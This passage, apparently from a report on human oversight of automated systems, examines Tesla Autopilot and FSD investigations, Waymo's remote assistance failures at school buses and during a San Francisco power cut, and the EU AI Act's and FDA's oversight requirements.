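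In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software, nine of them frontal. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. Philip Koopman, an automated driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". The 20 crashes alone are weak evidence for his claim, because nobody can tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage.

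By January 2026 Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether drivers of those cars pay more attention, which is the subject of the query.

### Full Self-Driving in fog and glare

NHTSA's investigation of FSD concerns a different failure of supervision, in which the driver does not know that the system can no longer see properly. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Marquette (2026) explains in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* that if NHTSA finds a defect at this stage and the company refuses to issue a recall, the agency can convene a panel to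 decide whether to force one.

Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras, and to alert the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla started work on an improvement on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that there were more such crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data made them hard to find.

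Fog and low sun also make it harder for the driver to see. In the earlier example, a second checker added little when both checkers tended to fail on the same cases. A driver in fog similarly adds little unless an early warning gives her time to slow down.

In a 2024 update, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Softening an alert can be reasonable, since frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the changes and whether it had studied their effect on drivers.

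In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain 15 public statements. Someone who had been using a phone at the wheel asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether FSD allowed texting, and he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso with the seat tilted back and the steering wheel out of reach. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these statements has little reason to take over in fog. NHTSA also asked for a list of every kind of misuse Tesla had considered during development and what it had done about each.

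The investigation was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes a separate investigation into possible traffic violations by cars using FSD.

### The Benavides verdict

The Florida lawsuit was about who is responsible when a driver stops supervising. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the 45 mph limit and raised the speed to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

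The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Both sides agreed that Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision, but they disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking. About a minute earlier, McGee had received a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake.

The driver's testimony supported both sides. He accepted that driving safely was his job and that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, but he had believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of ownership he had received 23 strikeouts, and he had often used the Park-and-Drive method to resume the trip. He had already received one strikeout on the day of the crash, and one more chime would have triggered another.

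In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025), and assigned the other 67 per cent to McGee. Tesla must pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

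The appeal was pending in July, when business groups and several states filed briefs supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that the result may not carry over to most Autopilot deaths because the victim was usually the driver. In most states, a driver whom the jury considered mainly at fault would receive nothing. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had not agreed to supervise the car.

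### Does a maker have to design for misuse?

Under Florida law, one test is whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Another test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. A statement of intended use does not decide the outcome under either test, because a maker may also have to design for foreseeable misuse.

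The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to monitor drivers and provided automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written for four business groups, replies that none of these was standard in 2019. It argues that more sensitive braking would cause false stops and rear-end collisions, and that nobody needs a warning that looking for a phone while driving is dangerous. It also argues that makers will stop offering safety features if they must pay whenever reckless people misuse them.

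The argument about false braking is reasonable. The one about unsuitable roads is weaker, because the car's software already distinguished highways from other roads to apply the 45-mile limit. Since 2017, General Motors had also sold a Cadillac that restricted hands-free driving to mapped highways and monitored the driver's eyes, although one expensive model does not establish an industry standard. A restriction might not have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for the phone in any car.

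The 23 strikeouts are also evidence for both sides. McGee ignored many warnings, so it was reasonable for the jury to give him most of the blame. But Tesla hardly needed to foresee his misuse, since his car had been recording it for three months. A lockout that a driver can repeatedly evade is a poor safeguard, however much he is to blame for evading it.

The name "Autopilot" adds to the problem. NHTSA found that it suggests the driver is not in control, while competitors use words such as "assist". The Office of Senator Markey (2026) cites a December 2025 ruling by a California judge that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive. McGee, however, said that Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase, and there was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's best-known commercial. His beliefs came from the car itself and probably from online videos. For drivers like him, experience may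 matter more than the name, because each uneventful trip makes it seem that the car can manage without them.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla also defends its systems more broadly by arguing that they prevent more crashes than they cause. It has claimed that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving. According to the Office of Senator Markey, US lawmakers asked NHTSA in 2026 whether it had checked these claims, including Tesla's use of a five-second window before a crash to decide whether FSD was involved. In its own requests to Tesla, NHTSA uses 15 seconds for FSD and 30 for Autopilot. A longer window includes more crashes in which the system handed over too late for the driver to recover, but also more in which the system played no part.

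Crash figures for Autopilot are also hard to compare with those for manual driving, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose that cars crash on average once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads, whoever is driving. If 9 million of 10 million Autopilot miles are on highways, there will be 3.25 crashes on average. If only 3 million of 10 million manual miles are on highways, there will be 7.75 crashes. Autopilot then looks more than twice as safe, although it has no effect on the crash rate of either kind of road.

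Even if a fair comparison showed that Tesla's system reduced crashes overall, the system could still cause some that a stricter check on drivers' attention would have prevented. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage under FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. To compare the safety of these four ways of driving, the agency would also need complete crash counts and the types of road on which people drove those miles.

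## Remote helpers for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to supervise it, but it can send a request for advice to a person elsewhere. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 of these helpers on duty at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Unlike a Tesla driver, the helpers do not have to watch an uneventful road for hours, but they see each problem for only a few seconds, and many cars may need them at once.

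### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle, which still drives itself. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person steers and brakes over a network connection, so even a short delay can be dangerous.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car that meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual pattern, sends a question to a remote helper, for example about which lane the cones close. The helper sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and she can rewind the video. She can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. The car keeps assessing the scene while it waits and usually resolves the problem before she answers, and it can reject her advice.

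Other companies have similar arrangements. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Motional's cars propose a plan for the helper to approve or change. Tesla goes further and lets its helpers drive a stranded car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

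In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, safety researcher Philip Koopman says he thinks Waymo understates what its helpers do. He calls them remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. Miller (2026), by contrast, wants people to treat the partnership between helpers and cars as normal, not as a shameful secret. For safety, the label matters less than how much a helper's answer can change what the car does. In Austin, Texas, for example, a one-word answer set a stopped car moving.

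### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this sequence:

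1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

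There was no crash. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

The Waymo would have stayed within the law if it had not moved. The car had acted correctly and the mistake came from the human check, whereas in most of the earlier cases a person failed to catch a machine's mistake.

The car's ability to reject advice did not prevent this, probably because the advice supplied information the car lacked. A car that has detected a cyclist can reject a path into the cyclist's way, but a car that asks whether a bus has active signals because it cannot tell has little basis for overruling the answer. Waymo says that its cars also ask for help when they could confidently proceed without it, so this car may have had better evidence about the signals than this explanation assumes.

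The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the answer "No" does not show which one the helper got wrong.

Waiting for a bus with inactive signals wastes a little time, but passing one with active signals could kill a child, so Waymo could require two helpers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. This rule would double the work for each of these requests, and the second helper would add less protection than a fully independent checker because both helpers would see the same images.

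### What is still unknown about the helper

The NTSB has not yet published the facts that would explain the wrong answer:

- *View:* whether the helper could see the lights and stop arms, or whether something hid them
- *Delay:* how old the images were and how long the helper took to answer
- *Training:* whether Waymo had certified this helper for questions about school buses, and what the training covered
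- *Workload:* how many requests the helper had handled that morning and how long the shift had lasted

Waymo has described its general practices in a letter to Senator Edward Markey. Helpers must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. Waymo judges them on correctness and handling time. A helper who makes a mistake must retrain before returning to live work. Measuring handling time could encourage hasty answers, though there is no evidence that it did in Austin. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it followed the industry's best practice. The audit is useful evidence about procedures, but it does not show how often helpers give wrong answers.

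The NTSB's final report may answer some of these questions. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

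All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it reveals little about performance, since its cars resolve most requests themselves. The figure would be a poor measure of safety, because frequent requests may just reflect cautious programming, but outsiders need it to judge whether a company has enough helpers.

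Waymo was the only company with helpers overseas. About half of its helpers work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. The Austin helper was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain that error.

Markey also asked how long information takes to travel between the vehicle and the helper.

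| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 (500 at worst) |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 to the helper, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figures given |

According to the report, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A Waymo car's exchange with a helper takes about a fifth of a second longer when the helper is in the Philippines rather than at an American centre. That is little compared with the several seconds a person takes to look at the scene and respond. Ordinary delay is also unlikely to explain the Austin error, because a stop arm that is out for many seconds would still be visible in slightly old video.

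Fatigue may matter more, and the companies manage it differently. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The United States has no federal standard for these jobs.

Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office replied that the Austin case casts doubt on such assurances. The case shows that the car's own checks can fail to catch a false statement of fact, though a single case cannot show how often this happens.

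Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported on 31 March that Senator Edward J. Markey wanted federal safety officials to investigate. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for helpers' location, qualifications and connection delays, and require companies to report on remote assistance. The reporting requirement looks the most useful, especially if it covers wrong answers and waiting times.

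### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sent a helper a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

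In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above the usual level, and helpers took longer to respond. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

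Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those 11 hours. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so not every stop involved dark signals.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers might have to move cars in a particular order to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

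It is cautious for one car to wait for confirmation, but many cars waiting at once can block a street that an ambulance needs.

### Why the queue grows so quickly

A well-staffed service can suddenly fall behind. Suppose a company has 600 cars and ten helpers, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request per hour of driving, which produces about ten requests a minute. The helpers are busy half the time, and if requests arrive at random, about 96 per cent get an immediate response.

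During a power cut, each car asks once every 20 minutes of driving. That produces 30 requests a minute, so the queue at first grows by ten cars a minute. It then grows more slowly, because a car that is already waiting does not send new requests. If *N* cars each ask once every *T* minutes of driving, and the helpers can answer *K* requests a minute, the number of cars standing still levels off at about

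*N* − *KT*,

provided that this is well above zero. Here it is 600 − 20 × 20 = 200. A third of the fleet is standing still, and each request takes about ten minutes, although every helper is working without a pause.

Doubling the number of helpers would prevent the lasting queue, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Halving the time per answer would also work, at the risk of more mistakes like the one in Austin. The remaining option is to have cars ask for help half as often.

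Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need less confirmation at dark signals. It has also set up an alert for staff when such requests suddenly increase. Reducing confirmation is sensible, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals. But it removes some human checks when the streets are most disorderly, and it addresses only a cause that Waymo now knows about. If the mobile network failed instead, cars could lose contact with their helpers. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over somewhere safe in that case, but this may be hard if hundreds need to do so at once.

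A larger fleet would make simultaneous requests a bigger problem. An October 2026 headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) refers to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. At the February ratio of one helper to 43 cars, Waymo would need about 470 helpers on duty. It expects to need proportionally fewer because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves. That is plausible for ordinary days, but staffing for an average day leaves little spare capacity for a power cut.

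### Software failures at school buses

Waymo's cars had been illegally passing school buses for months before the helper's error in Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after one of the cars drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta, passing close to pupils who were getting off.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, describes a software fault that prioritised moving out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. A car could therefore stop correctly and then drive on, even without bad advice from a helper. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025.

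Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after the update. According to Michigan Public (2025), the district had already told Waymo about a car that passed a bus while a pupil was still in the road. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026.

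On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars, to determine whether Waymo's update was adequate and what caused the school bus incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and that opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the update failed.

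Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging, but a violation can lead to a citation only if it is recorded. Austin's buses have cameras for this purpose, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses, according to Koopman. The period since March also includes the summer holidays.

The software fault and the helper's error need different remedies, because an update that stops a car from giving priority to traffic flow does not protect it from a helper's wrong answer about the bus. The helper's error on 12 January happened after the update, but NHTSA has not disclosed how many of the other incidents after the update involved a helper. If many did, Waymo would need to change the questions, the helpers' training or the rules for accepting an answer.

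*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that new recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second problem resembles the school-bus fault because in both the car stops and then moves too soon.

### Waymo's overall crash record

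Waymo reported in its letter to Markey that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas.

This record does not rule out poor behaviour around school buses, because most illegal passes do not end in a crash. It also mostly reflects older software. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, and the recalled fault affected software released from 20 August, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.

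Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars violated school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Human drivers do not reliably follow these rules either, and in Austin five other cars passed the same bus that a Waymo did. A reader of Koopman's article asked whether worse performance in a few rare situations might be acceptable in exchange for many fewer deaths overall.

The Austin school district asked Waymo only to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would do so, and Koopman reports that it refused. He suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to keep them away from school buses. Any of these measures would have reduced the risk to pupils while Waymo worked on a fix, and kept most of the service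 running.

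## What European and American rules ask of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and describes what an overseer must be able to do, but as of December 2026 this requirement does not yet apply. Makers of medical devices in Europe and the United States already follow a different approach, called usability engineering, in which they test what users actually do with a device and whether they can use it safely.

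### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the Act applies to the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

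For example, the junior doctor with sixty patients on the night shift uses the collapsed-lung software on bedside images, although the developer intended it for images of standing patients. When the software flags nothing, she assumes the patient doesn't have a collapsed lung. The developer could have predicted this, so Article 14 covers the risk.

The article lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

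| The overseer must be able to | On the night shift |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The software recognises a bedside image and warns that its accuracy on such images is unknown |
| Remain aware of automation bias | An image without a flag carries the label "not yet read by a radiologist" |
| Interpret the output correctly | The doctor can see how likely a collapsed lung is and where on the image to look |
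| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can open any image and treat any patient, whatever the software shows |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button puts the images back in the order in which they arrived |

Meeting the last requirement takes more than an off switch. The Boeing 737 MAX had switches that stopped MCAS, but when the Ethiopian crew used them, the aircraft was already so badly out of trim that stopping MCAS did not make it safe.

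The requirement on automation bias is much weaker, because a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. The pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert were sure they would never do so. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. A regulator could object that Article 14 also requires the system to allow *effective* oversight, but the article does not define "effective" or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also omits time, which the NATO working group included in its conditions for meaningful control.

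Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Confirming separately makes the checkers' errors more independent, but they all start from the system's match, so they may share its mistakes.

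### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital, as the deployer, to follow the instructions for use. As far as it controls the input data, the hospital must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The night shift meets neither requirement, because the software receives images of patients lying in bed. The hospital would have to keep these images out of the software or persuade the developer to test and approve this use.

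The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is harder to judge whether the junior doctor has enough support, because Article 26 sets no limit on her workload and leaves deployers free to organise their resources. A regulator could argue that nobody can check images properly while looking after sixty patients, and the hospital could reply that staffing is its own decision.

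Once the software is in use, the hospital must monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the software may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

Six months of logs may not be enough to show whether the doctor's oversight works. Suppose the software processes 40 images a night, one in 100 shows a collapsed lung, and the software misses a fifth of these. In six months it will process about 7,300 images and miss about 15 collapsed lungs. If the doctor catches half of those, the true share she catches over the long run could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. The hospital would need several years of data, or results from other hospitals, to get a useful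 estimate.

An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system. Article 26 does not give them a say in the system's design, although users could help find problems like those on the night shift.

### Why the rules do not apply yet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices, so the later date applies to the X-ray software. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III were due to start.

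According to the regulation, the delay was mainly because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate the law's requirements into technical specifications. Without a standard on oversight, a provider has little guidance on what "effective" means.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards organisations, adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The oversight standard was still a draft that autumn. DIN, the German standards institute, lists the draft as published on 7 August and open for comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN describes it as general guidance and requirements for any sector, so it is unlikely to settle how many patients one doctor can safely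 cover.

Some systems will be exempt from the rules even after 2028. If a provider sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy the X-ray software in 2030 without either article applying, if the developer first sold it in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption lets hospitals keep equipment that works, but it also gives developers a reason to delay major improvements, including those to oversight.

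The regulation made three other changes that affect oversight:

- *Medical devices:* By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit some of the Act's requirements. Article 14 is among the requirements it can limit.
- *Training:* Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support this knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the training that Article 26 requires.
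- *Machinery:* AI in machinery will come under the machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching safety requirements by August 2028.

Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in cars and aircraft either. Lawmakers are supposed to write corresponding requirements into the separate laws for those products.

### Usability engineering for medical devices

European law already requires makers of medical devices to reduce the risk of use errors, taking into account the users' training and the place of use. The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes a process for doing so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recognises the standard and recommends a similar process in its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*:

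1. The manufacturer describes the intended users, their tasks and the environment in which they will work.
2. It identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or not at all.
3. It analyses how users might go wrong and why, drawing on observation and on problems with similar devices.
4. It tries out early versions with users and improves the design.
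5. It tests the final design with representative users in realistic conditions and investigates the cause of each error on a critical task. If an unacceptable risk remains, it redesigns the device and tests again.

The FDA prefers a safer design to a warning or more training, because warnings and training depend on people noticing and remembering them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also favors design to some extent, but its clause on automation bias concerns only whether overseers are aware of the bias.

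Recognising a collapsed lung on an image that the X-ray software hasn't flagged is a critical task. A realistic test would put junior doctors at a ward computer with bedside images, interrupt them with calls about other patients, and include some collapsed lungs that the software misses. If several doctors also miss them, the developer has to find out why and change the screen. Boeing's simulator sessions would have failed this standard because they left out the alerts that accompany a real sensor failure.

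These tests are usually small. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* participants is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A test with 15 participants has a 79 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects 10 per cent of users, but a 14 per cent chance of revealing one that affects 1 per cent. Such tests are therefore good at finding common problems, such as a confusing button, but poor at finding rare errors or measuring how often they happen. They also last only hours, so they will not show whether a doctor stops checking unflagged images after three months. A hospital has to observe the software in use to find that out.

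### When a human check replaces official review

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates software can also depend on whether a person can check its recommendations. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide on a diagnosis or treatment. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the collapsed-lung software remains a medical device.

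In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA warned of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on software. It said this is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of several options, or when an emergency leaves people too little time to consider other information. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that makes one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

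That change is reasonable, because adding bad options to a list does not help a doctor. The exemption as a whole is less well justified, because it assumes that professionals who can review the reasons for a recommendation will do so and will notice if it is wrong. In the Ohio State experiment, highlighting the relevant patient data next to a misleading prediction did not significantly change participants' ratings.

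### Does requiring oversight make systems safer?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such requirements can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they expected people to do things that people cannot do reliably, according to research, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He concluded that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms by creating a false sense of security, and that they let developers and agencies pass responsibility to whoever made the final decision.

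The Uber crash in Tempe supports the point about responsibility, because prosecutors charged the operator and not the company. She was looking at her phone, but the promise that a person would monitor the car had made a dangerous design seem acceptable.

Green's claim about human ability is too sweeping for medicine. Radiologists in the MASAI trial successfully overruled the AI, helped by long experience and by feedback on the women they recalled. Green studied government decisions, such as those about bail or benefits, where officials may never learn whether an algorithm was right.

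Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to review this justification before the algorithm is adopted. Producing the evidence would resemble usability testing. The final standard for Article 14 could take a similar approach by requiring providers to measure how many of the system's errors overseers catch. Even a large hospital would struggle to collect enough cases for this, but a provider could pool results from all its customers.

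### Conditions for effective oversight

Researchers who met in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, have tried to specify what effective oversight requires. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. By this definition, a hospital cannot show that its oversight is effective just by appointing an overseer.

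They divide the overseer's work into monitoring and intervention, and give three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. On the night shift, these would be:

- *Information is available:* The X-ray reaches the ward computer in time.
- *The overseer detects it:* The doctor opens the image although it has no flag.
- *She interprets it correctly:* She recognises the collapsed lung.
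- *She is able to act:* She has the skill, authority and willingness to treat the patient or call for help.
- *The intervention is feasible:* The equipment and any help she needs are available in time.

Oversight fails if any one of these five conditions fails. If each holds in 90 per cent of the cases in which the earlier ones hold, all five hold in 59 per cent of cases (0.9⁵). A doctor who succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each step would therefore fail to help about two in five of the patients whom the software misses.

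Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend at least three layers of oversight. The junior doctor oversees individual images in real time. A systemic overseer tracks the software's errors across many patients and can have it retrained or redesigned, and a compliance officer makes sure the hospital and the developer meet their obligations. The systemic overseer could discover that the software often fails on bedside images, which one doctor would be unlikely to notice from a few cases.

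The researchers also developed a template for documenting who oversees what, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two official overseers might each leave the checking to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee some systems in real time, and that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

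In earlier work, Sarah Sterz and others argue that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Article 14 mainly covers power and knowledge, with little on motivation. A tired or bored overseer may have both power and knowledge and still not look carefully.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops that studied how overseers experience the work. Small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked how an AI had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for points the AI had wrongly awarded, using what they had learned about its strengths and weaknesses, or to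 concentrate on borderline cases.

The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with other overseers and the AI. They then made paper models of screens that would help. The researchers derived twelve design considerations for oversight systems from these ideas and a theory of what makes work satisfying.

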